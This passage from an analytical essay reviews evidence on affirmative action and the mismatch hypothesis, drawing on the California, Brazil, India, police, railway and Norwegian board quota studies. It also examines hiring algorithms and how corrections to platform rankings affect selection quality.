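Selective campuses may have a larger *b*, which means that better preparation raises a student's chance of graduating more there. But mismatch also requires the lines to cross, so that below some level of preparation the less selective campus has the higher graduation rate. If a selective campus graduates both weak and strong students at higher rates than other campuses do, weak students still gain by going there, though less than strong ones.

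In their estimates for Black, Hispanic and Native American students at the University of California (UC), the lines do cross. For UCLA, one of the most selective campuses, and Riverside, the least selective, their figures imply this difference in percentage points:

UCLA's graduation rate − Riverside's = −4.6 + 7.1 × preparation

A minority student with average preparation for the group is 4.6 percentage points less likely to graduate at UCLA than at Riverside. A student one standard deviation below that average is 11.7 points less likely, and a student one standard deviation above it is 2.5 points more likely. The chances are equal at about 0.65 standard deviations above the average, so most minority students would have been more likely to graduate at Riverside. But many of the estimated differences between campuses were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

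Plenty of research also shows that more selective universities raise their students' earnings and their chance of a degree. Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim (2024), in *The long-run impacts of banning affirmative action in US higher education*, describe the balance as a "quality-fit tradeoff". When preferential treatment ends and its beneficiaries move to less selective universities, they should do better on average if fit matters more than quality, and worse if it matters less.

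### California's ban

In 1996 California's voters approved Proposition 209, which stopped public universities from giving preferential treatment by race, starting with the students who entered in 1998. Before the ban, in 1994 and 1995, minority applicants to Berkeley across a wide middle range of academic scores were 80 percentage points more likely to get in than white and Asian applicants with the same scores. *Affirmative Action and Racial Integration* (Bleemer and Jaynes, 2025) reports that the ban cut Berkeley's minority undergraduate enrolment by 40%. Students who would have gone to Berkeley or UCLA went to less selective campuses instead. There they took the places of weaker minority applicants, who went to colleges outside the UC system.

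Arcidiacono's team compared minority students who enrolled at UC in the three years before the ban with those who enrolled in the three years after. The share who graduated within five years rose by 4.4 percentage points. The team credited only 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to better matching of students to campuses, so the full rise overstates the support for the mismatch hypothesis. They attributed between 18% and 59% to changes in who enrolled, and the remaining 23% to 64% to other responses, such as campuses working harder to stop students dropping out. White students' graduation rate also rose, by 2.5 points, although the ban hardly changed which campuses they attended.

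*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209* (Zachary Bleemer, 2021) follows applicants instead. It links every California resident who applied to UC as a first-year student between 1994 and 2002 to national degree records and California wage records. Its difference-in-differences estimates compare the change in outcomes for minority applicants with the change for white and Asian applicants who had similar grades and test scores and came from the same high schools. The main estimates compare the two years before the ban on affirmative action with the two years after.

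| Outcome | Change for minority applicants, relative to white and Asian applicants |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at Berkeley, UCLA or San Diego | −7.6 points |
| Bachelor's degree within six years, all minority applicants | Unclear (between −1.7 and +0.3 points) |
| Bachelor's degree within six years, least-prepared quarter | −4.3 points |
| Degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | −1.0 point |
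| Graduate degree | −1.3 points |
| Average yearly wages from age 24 to 34 | −5% |

These figures average over all minority applicants, including many who would have gone to the same college anyway, so the effect on those who moved was probably much larger. The loss of bachelor's degrees occurred entirely among the least-prepared quarter, the students who would gain most from a ban if the mismatch hypothesis were correct.

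Bleemer also used course records from five campuses to test directly whether being less prepared than their classmates holds students back. Before the ban, minority students got lower grades in introductory science courses than other students and were 11 percentage points less likely to go on to the next course. Those gaps disappeared when he compared students with similar preparation. After the ban, minority students' test scores ranked about four percentiles higher in their classes. Their grades and persistence did not change noticeably, though both should have improved if being behind had been the problem. Four percentiles is a small change, however, so the test is weaker evidence about students who are very far behind.

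### Why the two California studies disagree

Both teams had UC's admissions data from the same years. The most important difference is that one measured graduation among people who enrolled at UC and the other among applicants.

Suppose 100 minority students enrol before a ban and 60 of them graduate. The ban then shuts out the ten least prepared, three of whom would have graduated. Of the 90 who still enrol, 57 graduate, so the graduation rate rises from 60% to 63% although nobody's chances have improved. If two of the ten who were shut out graduate from another college, the original 100 earn 59 degrees instead of 60, so the graduation rate among applicants falls by one point even though the rate among enrolled students rises by three.

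Arcidiacono's team tried to adjust for this problem, but that was difficult because UC, to protect privacy, had given them test scores and school grades only in broad bands. The minority students within each band were probably stronger after the ban than before. Bleemer reports that when he replaced the bands with exact scores, the team's estimated increase in minority graduation disappeared.

The studies also differ in their comparison groups. The 4.4-point rise is a simple before-and-after change. If white students' 2.5-point rise shows what would have happened anyway, only 1.9 points are left to explain. Bleemer's estimates include such a comparison, but the ban also affected his comparison group, because white and Asian applicants took places that minority applicants lost. They outnumbered minority applicants by more than four to one, so their average gain was small, and he calculates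 that these gains could account for at most a fifth of his estimates.

He thinks the true share is smaller, because white and Asian applicants seem to have gained little. In 1996 and 1997, Berkeley guaranteed admission above a certain academic score and took only about half of those just below it. White and Asian applicants just above and just below that score earned similar wages in their early thirties. Most of those Berkeley rejected went to universities that were about as good. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit, but it fits his other evidence that a place at a selective university is worth more to people with worse alternatives.

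Bleemer's criticism is weaker against the part of the rise that Arcidiacono's team credited to matching. They estimated that part by comparing campuses before the ban, and worried that the strongest minority students had chosen the top campuses, which would make the comparison understate mismatch. Their result and Bleemer's could both be right. Some weaker students may have done better at Riverside than they would have at UCLA, while others lost their place at UC and did worse at the colleges that took them. Arcidiacono's team said they could tell little about the second group, but Bleemer's data include it, and a policymaker deciding whether to end preferential treatment has to count it.

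### What remains in dispute

Richard Sander, a law professor and probably the best-known advocate of the mismatch hypothesis, called Bleemer's results "demonstrably wrong" in 2020, shortly before Californians voted on repealing the ban. He also told The College Fix, a conservative news site, that nobody should trust the results while the university kept the data secret. His objection to the secrecy is reasonable, particularly because UC employed Bleemer at the time, but it doesn't show that Bleemer made a mistake.

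Sander's main evidence was that the number of minority students at UC had passed its old level within a few years of the ban. William Kidder rightly replied in the Civil Rights Project's *Fact Check and Research Synthesis* (2020) that a rising total can't establish what the ban did. Minority students rose from 38% of California's public high school graduates in 1995 to 45% in 2005, and UC was expanding, so their numbers would have grown under almost any policy. Their share of UC's first-year students from those schools fell from 20% to 15% when the ban took effect.

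The two sides also disagree about whether the ban put people off applying. Sander and a co-author found that admitted minority students became more likely to enrol after the ban, and suggested that they liked knowing nobody could attribute their place to their race. Kidder replied that other studies found the opposite, and that UC had cut its fees while its competitors were raising theirs. Earlier researchers had no application data, so they looked at where students sent their test scores, and concluded that only weak candidates had stopped applying. Bleemer, who had the actual applications, estimates that about 1,200 fewer Black and Hispanic students applied each year, a fall of 12% to 13%, and that UC would have admitted almost 80% of the missing applicants. His estimates of degrees and wages do not include them.

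Bleemer's wage results need more caution than his results on degrees, because minority applicants' relative wages were already falling before the ban. When he ranks each applicant's wages against those of college-educated Californians of the same ethnicity, the earlier trend disappears and a drop of about one percentile remains in 1998, worth roughly $1,900 a year. But his data don't include the wages of people who left California, worked for the federal government or were self-employed.

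The wage loss is entirely among Hispanic applicants. Black applicants' access to selective campuses fell by at least as much, yet he found no sign that their wages fell. The Black sample is small, so the study could have missed a real loss. Taken at face value, though, the result means that affirmative action at UC did little for Black applicants' pay. That isn't mismatch, because they didn't gain from the ban either, but it weakens the case for the policy as a way to close the income gap between Black and white people.

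### Four states, and a difference between women and men

Antman and colleagues studied Texas, California, Washington and Florida, the first four states to ban affirmative action in admissions. They used census surveys of adults aged 25 to 51 to compare people who were under 17 when their state's ban took effect with people who were older. They grouped people by where they were born, so it doesn't matter whether someone applied to college or later moved away. They could also use states without bans as a comparison, which let them estimate the effect on each ethnic group separately.

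Hispanic women lost the most. Their rate of college completion fell by 4 percentage points, their employment by 3.6 points and their earnings by 8.1%. Black women's earnings fell by 4.2%, but that estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. White women's earnings rose by 3.3%. The effects on men were small at most. Some estimates suggest that Black men's earnings and employment rose, as the mismatch hypothesis predicts, but those estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive.

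Girls tend to do better at school than boys, and the gap is wider among minority groups, so minority women may have been better prepared than minority men to benefit from a selective university. If so, the average effect of preferential treatment combines gains for well-prepared people with no effect, or a small loss, for others.

However, the Hispanic women's losses are so large that they are hard to explain by admissions alone. Bleemer found a 5% fall in wages among people who had applied to UC. The loss here is larger, even though it is measured across all Hispanic women born in these four states, most of whom never applied to a selective university. Something else may have changed for young Hispanic women in those states at about the same time. The estimate for their earnings is also positive in Texas but negative in the other three states. Texas had guaranteed university places to the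 top students of every high school, which may explain some of the difference, but Antman and colleagues say the reason isn't clear.

### Quotas in Brazil and India

In the American studies, most people who lost a place at a selective university still went to college somewhere, but in Brazil many had no such alternative. Only about 17% of young Brazilian adults are in higher education, and public universities charge no tuition. Since 2012, every federal university has had to reserve half its places for students from public high schools. Half of those reserved places go to students from low-income families. Within each half, the university sets aside places for Black, mixed-race and Indigenous students, and committees check their claims about their race.

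Zeidan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions*, reviewed only studies of these quotas that had a credible way to isolate cause and effect. Racial quotas raised the share of Black students, while quotas based on income alone did not. The increase was largest in the most competitive courses, where any mismatch should be worst. But students who entered through quotas narrowed the gap in marks with their classmates as graduation approached, and they went on to better jobs or pay, though the gains were uneven. Many who graduated would otherwise have had no route into higher education.

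The gap in marks would also narrow if the weakest students dropped out, so the narrowing is weaker evidence than it seems. The results on earnings are more persuasive. Antman and colleagues describe a study by Machado and others of a selective Brazilian university that reserved 45% of the places in each course for Black and low-income students. Minority applicants who narrowly got in earned 14% more after college than those who narrowly missed out. The study compared applicants with nearly identical exam scores, so differences in preparation can't explain the result.

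Machado's team also found that other students on the same courses lost a similar amount, including minority students who had got in without the quota. Zeidan and colleagues had concluded that quotas harmed only the applicants they displaced. Evidence from one university isn't enough to overturn a national review, but the finding suggests that a quota might help the people it admits while making the same course worth less to others from their group. This could happen because employers trust the degree less, but that is a guess.

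Evidence from India bears on a different complaint, that the better-off members of a disadvantaged group take the benefits. George Sher and others made this complaint against compensation in the 1970s, and Sowell has made it about quotas around the world. Lee tested it on India's quotas for Other Backward Classes in *Does Affirmative Action Work?* (2019). Several states had introduced these quotas decades before 1994, when the remaining states adopted them and the central government applied them to its own hiring. In the states that adopted quotas in 1994, Lee compared people from these castes who came of age before and after that year with people from other castes. He then compared these states with those that already had quotas, to allow for national trends.

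The quotas added between a quarter and three-quarters of a year of schooling and raised the chance of holding a middle-class job by one to four percentage points. Small effects are expected, because these are averages over the entire group, most of whom never got a reserved place. People from moderately educated families gained somewhat more, but Lee found no large difference between rich and poor nationwide. He suggests that these castes had too few highly educated families to take most of the places. In the wealthiest states, where such families are more common, he found some evidence that they captured more of the benefit. If his explanation is right, the better-off should capture more of the benefit as a policy succeeds and creates more such families.

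Some of the gain may come from people who never use a quota. Lee cites research by Gaurav Khanna which found that members of eligible groups stayed in education longer because they now had a realistic chance of a reserved job or university place. Bleemer saw the reverse in California, where the end of preferential treatment stopped qualified students from applying. Lee also found that the quotas raised the share of people who knew a doctor, teacher or senior official from their own caste by one to five percentage points.

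Guilhem Cassan found that the benefits of India's caste quotas went mostly to men, whereas American bans on affirmative action seem to have hurt women most. The two results don't support a general rule about which sex gains. They would fit the idea that the benefits go to whichever members of a group are best able to use the places on offer.

### Enrolment since the 2023 ruling

The Supreme Court's ruling against Harvard extended California's ban on affirmative action to the whole country, starting with students who entered in autumn 2024. Bleemer had told Gupta, in *California's long-standing affirmative action ban hints at what's to come*, that California was the closest available model of what would follow, and he has been largely right about enrolment.

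Class Action, an advocacy group, compared first-year enrolment in 2024 at more than 3,000 colleges with the average for the two previous years, as Insight Into Academia's *New Data Show Shifting Enrollment Patterns After End of Race-Conscious Admissions* describes. Particle.news' *Post‑Affirmative Action Study Shows Diversity Shift From Elite Colleges to Public Flagships* gives the group's figures:

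| Type of college | Black first-year students | Hispanic first-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy League and similar | −25.5% | −14.8% |
| All that admit fewer than 25% of applicants | −16.3% | −1.8% |
| States' flagship public universities | +8.4% | +7.7% |

This is the same cascade as in California. According to The College Fix, James Murphy, who led the research, said that well-qualified minority students were never going to give up on college because an elite one had rejected them. The same article describes Sander's analysis of law schools, which also found that Black and Hispanic students moved between schools without their total number falling. But the flagships' gains were uneven. The Hechinger Report found that Black enrolment was flat or falling at 20 of the 50.

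Before-and-after counts like these can't separate the ruling's effect from other changes that year. A study in FutureEd's *From the Field* comes closer by using a comparison group of military academies, which the ruling didn't bind, and public colleges in states that had already banned affirmative action. It found that minority students who scored above 1300 out of 1600 on the SAT, the main admissions test, became up to 10 percentage points less likely to enrol at highly selective universities.

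Enrolment at the top colleges kept changing after the first year. Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) reports that 25 of 27 elite colleges had a smaller share of Black first-year students in 2025 than in 2023, and 21 had a smaller Hispanic share. *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year* (Muir, 2026) reports that Harvard's Black share fell from 18% in the last class before the ruling to 14%, 11.5% and then 9.3% in 2026. The Asian American share rose from 37% in 2024 to 43.2%. Students can decline to state their race, and 9% of Harvard's latest class did, so small changes from year to year may mean little, but the halving of the Black share over three years is much harder to dismiss.

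Black enrollment has moved in different directions at other colleges. At Duke, Black students fell from 7% to 5% of the entering class in 2026, as The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026) reports in *Black First-Year Enrollment Is Down at Duke University*. *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale* (Cane, 2026) reports increases at Princeton and Columbia that year. A year earlier, the number of new Black students at Princeton had fallen by nearly half, one of the steepest losses, according to *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (Binkley, 2025). The overall effect depends on which colleges are counted. Robert VerBruggen's analysis of federal data through 2024, in the Manhattan Institute's *New Report*, describes the changes at the most selective colleges as "noticeable, though modest".

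None of this tests the mismatch hypothesis yet. Most students who entered in 2024 will graduate in 2028, and their wages will take years longer to measure. If the hypothesis holds, minority students who would once have gone to Harvard or Duke should graduate at higher rates from the universities they chose instead than they would have from Harvard or Duke. That will be hard to detect in simple graduation rates, because those universities now enrol stronger minority students, which should raise minority graduation rates there even if the hypothesis is false.

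### What this predicts for rankings

The claims below about rankings are inferences from evidence on universities and public jobs. The evidence on students suggests that moving someone up a ranking will usually help them if they can do the work, and will help most if they had few other ways to be found. A capable electrician with no reviews may get her first job through a higher ranking, and the review from that job can bring in the next one. An electrician who is already fully booked would gain little, just as white and Asian applicants who narrowly got into Berkeley gained little from admission.

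University admissions are an imperfect guide to platform rankings because universities teach the people they admit. Students who arrive behind have years to catch up, and the Brazilian students seem to have partly done so. A platform only introduces a worker to a customer, who expects a good job on the first day. A good match should therefore matter more on a platform than at a university, and a bad one may also do lasting harm to the worker's record.

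A bad first review can lower a newcomer's score much more than a good one raises it. Suppose a platform scores workers out of five and limits the effect of any single review by averaging a newcomer's ratings with five imaginary ratings of 4.5. A first review of five stars raises her score from 4.5 to 4.58, while a first review of one star lowers it to 3.92. Newcomers would need seven five-star first reviews for every one-star review to keep their average score at 4.5. A correction that moved people up for work they couldn't do might therefore leave them ranked lower than before, once their reviews were included. If the ranking also used similar workers' reviews to score newcomers, the bad reviews could hurt people in the same group whom the platform had never moved.

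This is a stronger reason to check candidates' suitability than to avoid corrections. When a re-ranking rule reorders people with nearly equal relevance, as in Singh and Joachims's six-person list, the lines in Arcidiacono's formula have little room to cross. The risk grows when the rule has to move people up from far down the list to meet its target, or when the platform's measure of relevance is too poor to identify suitable candidates.

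A platform could test this by recording how well each candidate seems to fit the job, then applying the correction to a random half of its searches. It would track the candidates' hires, reviews, repeat customers and income for at least a year. If the mismatch hypothesis is right, the correction will raise later income for candidates who fit well and lower it for those below some level of fit. Customers may review some groups unfairly, so the platform would also need a measure such as whether the worker finished the job or had to redo it.

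The California dispute shows whom the platform should count. If it looked only at workers still active at the end of the year, it would leave out those who had left after bad reviews, and the correction would appear to have worked well. It should follow everyone who was eligible to be moved up, including people who never got hired, and ideally find out what those who left earned elsewhere. Even then it would miss capable people who never signed up because they expected to be ranked at the bottom. Bleemer could estimate how many such people there were in California because he had yearly counts of the graduates of each public high school who were qualified to apply, but a hiring platform seldom has similar data.

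## What a correction costs in quality

Whether a correction makes the selection worse depends on why the ranking had placed the group low.

Suppose an employer can interview two of four candidates. Three are from group A and are worth 10, 9 and 8 to the employer, and one is from group B and is worth 9.5. The employer underrates B candidates by 20%, so it scores this one at 7.6 and interviews the 10 and the 9, worth 19 in total. If a rule reserves one place for group B, the employer interviews the 10 and the 9.5 instead, and the total rises to 19.5. But if the B candidate is worth only 7.6, the same rule lowers the total to 17.6. The employer's scores are 10, 9, 8 and 7.6 in both cases, so it can't use them to tell which case it is in.

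### When the ranking marks a group down

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when a reserved place raises quality on average. Their model was motivated by the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In the model, two groups, A and B, have the same distribution of true ability, but the employer divides every B candidate's value by some number greater than 1. A few candidates are far better than the rest, as with scientists' citations or musicians' sales.

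Even when the bias is real, the rule doesn't always raise quality. It changes the outcome only when no B candidate has made the shortlist, and if the bias is mild, that usually means the best B candidate really is weaker than the A candidate who would be dropped. If the two groups are equal in size and the chance that a candidate is worth at least *t* is 1/*t*², Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula implies that, for a shortlist of two, the rule raises average quality only if the employer marks B candidates down by more than about 46%. For a shortlist of five, a markdown of 20% is just enough, because the fifth-best A candidate is easier to beat than the second-best. With a 20% markdown, the rule changes about 37% of shortlists of two but only 8% of shortlists of five.

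The case for a reserved place is much stronger when an employer never considers group B. With the same spread of ability, the rule then raises the average quality of a shortlist of two as long as group B is more than a quarter the size of group A, because the best candidate in a small group is often better than the second-best in a large one.

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extended the model to ranked lists. It proved that, under fairly natural assumptions about how ability is spread, simple minimum-share rules recover almost all the quality lost to the bias. These results depend on the groups having equally good candidates, which critics of corrections often dispute, and they don't show that any actual ranking is biased.

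### When a group's scores are only noisier

An employer may also judge one group less accurately without underrating it on average. A recruiter who has seen few foreign degrees, for example, may overrate some of them and underrate others. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) showed that in this case, if true quality is distributed the same way in both groups, selecting from them at more equal rates can raise the average quality of the people selected, compared with picking the highest estimates regardless of group.

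Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10 in each. An employer measures A candidates exactly, but B candidates' scores include random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The employer selects the top 10% of all candidates.

| How the employer selects | Places going to group B | Average true quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 69% | 63.9 |
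| Same selection rate for both groups | 50% | 65.0 |
| Highest scores after discounting the noisy ones | 31% | 65.3 |

Selecting on raw scores favours group B, because lucky errors push many ordinary B candidates over the cut-off. Equal selection rates prevent some of these mistakes and so raise quality. Emelianov and his co-authors proved that, in their model, equal rates always raise quality compared with ignoring group membership when the employer selects in a single step. If the employer interviews a shortlist first, equal rates at the shortlisting stage can lower quality slightly.

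The last row uses the formula for statistical discrimination with a reliability of 0.5, which pulls each B candidate's score halfway back to the group average. This gives the best selection possible from these scores, but B candidates now get fewer than a third of the places even though they are just as good. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) notes that an employer who discounts scores this way will under-select the noisier group whenever fewer than half of candidates get in.

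So if a group with noisy scores ranks low in a competition for few places, noise alone can't be the reason. Unless the group's candidates really are weaker, the ranking must also be discounting their scores or marking the group down. If it is discounting correctly, equal selection rates lower average quality, but by less than half a point in this example. Measuring group B as accurately as group A would raise average quality by more than two points, to 67.6, and would give the groups half the places each. This supports improving the information rather than correcting the ranking. A quota might also push employers to improve their information, as US contractor rules seem to have done.

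### Police quotas and crime

Some of the strictest quotas in the United States came from lawsuits against police departments. According to McCrary's 2003 draft of *The Effect of Court-Ordered Hiring Quotas on the Composition and Quality of Police*, about a third of 314 large city departments faced a class action for discriminating against Black applicants. Three-quarters of those departments lost, and courts imposed hiring quotas on almost 90% of those that lost.

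Nearly every case concerned the entrance exam. Detroit gave applicants a three-hour IQ test, and between 1967 and 1971 about 81% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants passed its exams. The test in Washington, D.C. asked for the nearest meaning of "promontory". Under the legal theory behind these cases, a department could keep an exam that excluded Black applicants at a higher rate if it showed that the exam predicted job performance. The quotas therefore tended to apply to departments with little evidence that the way they ranked applicants predicted performance.

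McCrary (2008) estimated that the lawsuits raised the Black share of newly hired officers by 14 percentage points. He found no effect on city crime rates, but arrests per crime fell slightly.

An earlier study by John Lott found that such agreements raised crime, which he blamed on lower hiring standards. Garner, Harvey and Johnson (2019), in *Estimating Effects of Affirmative Action in Policing*, explain that Lott used 19 Justice Department agreements that were still in force in 1987. He therefore left out quotas that had already ended and all those from private lawsuits, although private parties brought 80% of the suits McCrary studied. McCrary also doubted Lott's explanation, because departments usually compared applicants with others of the same race and so did not need to lower the standard for white applicants. Garner and her co-authors repeated the analysis with newer difference-in-differences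 methods and better court records, which separated departments that had to follow a plan from those that had only been sued. They found no significant effect on reported crime or on the share of crimes that police cleared by arrest.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because a hiring quota changes a police force slowly. McCrary estimated that only about 4% of Chicago's officers left each year. At that rate, changing a group's share of new hires by 14 points changes its share of the force by less than 5 points after ten years. If the officers hired because of the quota were somewhat less effective, the difference would be hard to find in a city's crime figures.

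Reported crime is also a poor measure of police work, since it can rise because victims trust the police more. Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal found that when departments employed more women, victims reported more of the violent crimes against women, while killings by partners fell. A citywide average can also hide gains for one group. *The impact of affirmative action litigation on police killings of civilians* (Cox, Cunningham and Ortega, 2021) summarises research by Harvey and Mattia (2022), who found that the lawsuits reduced the number of crime victims and that the fall was much larger among Black residents.

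### Caste quotas on the railways

Output is easier to measure on a railway. *Does Affirmative Action Reduce Productivity?* (Deshpande and Weisskopf, 2014) studied Indian Railways, which had about 1.5 million staff and was the world's largest employer subject to affirmative action. It estimated how much passenger and freight traffic each of eight regional zones should have carried from 1980 to 2002, given its staff, equipment and fuel. It treated any gap between estimated and actual traffic as a difference in productivity, then tested whether that difference was related to the share of staff from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes.

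Their most useful results concern administrators and professionals. Without the quota, many of the lower-caste workers in unskilled jobs would still have been hired, but almost none of those in the top two grades would have been. If the quota put less capable people in charge, zones with more lower-caste managers should have been less productive. Deshpande and Weisskopf found no sign of this, and in some of their estimates those zones did better.

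The quota didn't assign managers to zones at random, so something else might explain the pattern. For example, a zone that was modernising quickly might have filled more of its reserved posts. Deshpande and Weisskopf examined how the railway fills its jobs and concluded that such explanations were unlikely. Still, with only eight zones, the study could easily have missed a small loss. The result is most useful as evidence against the claim that large gaps in exam marks must lead to large losses at work.

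### Norway's boardrooms

Norway required large companies to reserve about 40% of their board seats for each sex. Women's share of seats rose from 5% in 2001 to 40% in 2008, according to *Does gender-balancing the board reduce firm value?*, a working paper by Espen Eckbo, Knut Nygaard and Karin Thorburn. Critics of quotas often cite a 2012 estimate by Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar that the law reduced the value of the firms it covered by roughly a fifth.

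Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2021), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, re-examined the estimate and found several problems. The estimate relied partly on how share prices moved when news of the quota came out, but it is hard to tell what investors learned on which day. If they already expected the law, or if other news came out that day, the price change is a poor measure of the quota's effect.

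The original estimate also did not account enough for share prices moving together. If a researcher treats the returns of 100 firms on one day as independent when the correlation between any two is just 0.1, the true margin of error for their average return is 3.3 times as large as the researcher thinks. A fall that looks convincing may then be ordinary market movement on the Oslo exchange.

The longer-term comparison had different weaknesses. Firms that had few women on their boards differed from other firms in other ways, and the financial crisis hit while the law's effects were still emerging. Once Eckbo and his co-authors dealt with these problems, the effect on firm value was no longer statistically significant. Share prices vary so much, though, that a moderate loss could go undetected.

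The firms' behavior is more persuasive evidence. A firm that expected new directors to reduce its value by a fifth could have kept all its men and added seats for women, or switched to a legal form that the quota didn't cover. According to the working paper, firms did not enlarge their boards, and there was no significant evidence that they changed legal form to escape the law. Nor were there signs that qualified women were scarce. In 2019 Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors reported that the women who joined boards after the reform were better qualified, on paper, than the women who had served before it, so the old way of choosing directors had apparently missed many capable women.

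Later researchers could not confirm a large loss from any of these quotas. But police exams, railway exams and boardroom contacts may have been poor predictors of job performance, so correcting an accurate ranking could cause a larger loss.

### A hiring model that takes chances

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) tested ranking software more directly, using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, finance and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

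The team built a standard model that learned from past interviews which applicants the company was likely to hire. They then built another that added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The bonus is larger for applicants who differ from those the model has learned about. Two applicants may each have a predicted chance of 20%, but if one has an unusual background, the prediction for that applicant could be badly wrong in either direction. The model selects the unusual applicant for an interview and learns from the result. It gives no points for belonging to a disadvantaged group, although race and gender are among the characteristics that can make an applicant unusual.

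| Who or what chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with the uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 27% |
| Standard model with group quotas | about 13% | about 10% |

The bonus model greatly improved on the recruiters in both diversity and hiring rate, but its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the standard model's. That gap had closed by the end of the 16-month test, though the estimates over time are noisy. When the team hid race, ethnicity and gender from the bonus model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the hiring rate fell slightly.

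The quota result is probably weaker evidence against quotas than it looks. The quotas raised the Black and Hispanic share by about nine percentage points. Even if the company had hired none of those extra people, the hiring rate should have fallen only from 32% to about 29%. The quotas covered other groups too, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Li and her co-authors attribute the drop to enforcing the quota within each batch of 100 applicants, which usually meant choosing one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however strong or weak the batch was. A quota over a whole year would probably reduce the hiring rate much less.

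The models' hiring rates are all estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the models chose. The team inferred how those people would have done from similar applicants who did get interviews. This would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data don't record. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people strict recruiters let through were no more likely to be hired than those lenient recruiters let through. This suggests that recruiters weren't spotting differences in quality that the data missed.

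A larger concern is that the study defines a good applicant as one the company hires, so the measure is biased if the company's interviewers are. Only 296 people in the data used to build the models had performance ratings, too few to show whether the models chose better workers.

### What happened when evaluators saw AI scores

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran two field experiments using a real web developer vacancy. In one, they told some applicants that AI would assess them and others that a hiring team would. The gender gap in completing the application was 36% smaller in the AI group, because more women and fewer men finished. The quality of the completed applications did not fall.

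In the other experiment, people in the tech industry rated the applications. They rated women much lower than men when they could see names, but equally when they couldn't. This is good evidence that the evaluators were marking women down, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. When evaluators saw both the names and the AI's scores, the gap disappeared. Combining the two experiments, the researchers estimated that AI raised women's representation by 30% in the top half of applicants and by 160% in the top tenth.

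The AI tool didn't give women extra weight or reserve places for them, so the experiments show the possible effects of better information rather than the effects of a group correction. The experiments also measured quality by ratings, without checking how well the applicants would have built websites.

### When a platform boosted paying workers

*How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) found a clear loss in quality. In 2019 a large online job platform randomly divided 465,000 employers into two groups. For one group, it moved workers who paid for premium membership to the top of the search results, where they appeared as advertisements.

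The boost raised the share of employers who clicked on at least one premium worker by 1.6 percentage points, from 24.8%, and employers also invited more of these workers to apply. But employers didn't hire more premium workers, and they hired fewer of the workers whom the boost had pushed down. The share of employers who hired anyone fell by 0.26 percentage points, from 29.3%, or 0.9% in relative terms. The researchers calculate that this would cost the platform more than four million dollars in fees over three months if an average job lasted a month.

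The platform sold these boosts rather than giving them to a disadvantaged group. A worker's willingness to pay is no sign that earlier rankings underrated them, so the experiment resembles the case in which the B candidate really is worth 7.6. It shows that moving people up for reasons unrelated to fit can waste employers' attention, even when employers are free to ignore the boosted workers. It doesn't show whether a group correction would do the same, which depends on why the group ranked low. LinkedIn's A/B test of gender re-ranking, for example, found no significant loss on the company's business measures.

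The 0.9% figure is also approximate because both groups of employers were hiring from the same pool. A worker pushed down the ranking in a boosted search was still available to other employers, so the comparison could overstate the effect of boosting premium workers in every search.

### How an operator could find out why a group ranks low

A platform's records of past hires leave out rejected candidates, whose performance matters most here. In the opening example, the employer has records of how the 10 and the 9 turned out but none for the B candidate, so it can't know whether that person was worth 9.5 or 7.6. More years of records wouldn't help if the employer kept rejecting the same kinds of people.

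Looking instead at how well an employer's few B hires have done can be misleading. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that an employer can hold group B to a higher standard without its B hires being exceptionally good. Suppose two university departments each choose every year between one A candidate and one B candidate, each equally likely to be worth 1, 5, 9 or 13. One department hires the B candidate only if they are more than twice as good as the A candidate, and the other only if they are more than three times as good.

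The less biased department hires the B candidate in four of the sixteen possible pairings, and those hires average 10 points. The more biased department hires the B candidate in only three, and those hires average 9, because it turns away a 13-point B candidate who was competing with a 5-point A candidate. Its B hires outscore its A hires by 0.6 points instead of 1.3, so anyone comparing the two departments would probably conclude that the more biased one was fairer.

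Counting hires doesn't solve the problem either. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a method for estimating an employer's bias from how often it hires from each group, but the method assumes that the groups are equally good. If they aren't, anyone using it will mistake a real difference for bias, or miss bias that a real difference hides.

An operator needs outcome data on people it would normally have passed over, and the most direct way to get it is to move some of those people up the ranking at random. In a random sample of searches, a hiring platform could swap the lowest-ranked group A candidate on the first page with the highest-ranked group B candidate below that page. It would then compare the swapped and unswapped searches on how often they led to a hire and how well the work went.

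If the swapped searches do better, the ranking placed group B too low and a correction should raise quality. If they do worse, the ranking was accurate for these candidates, at least on average. If the results are about the same, the correction has almost no effect on quality at that point in the list. Detecting small effects takes a lot of data. If 10% of untouched searches lead to a hire, the platform would need about 3,800 searches of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%.

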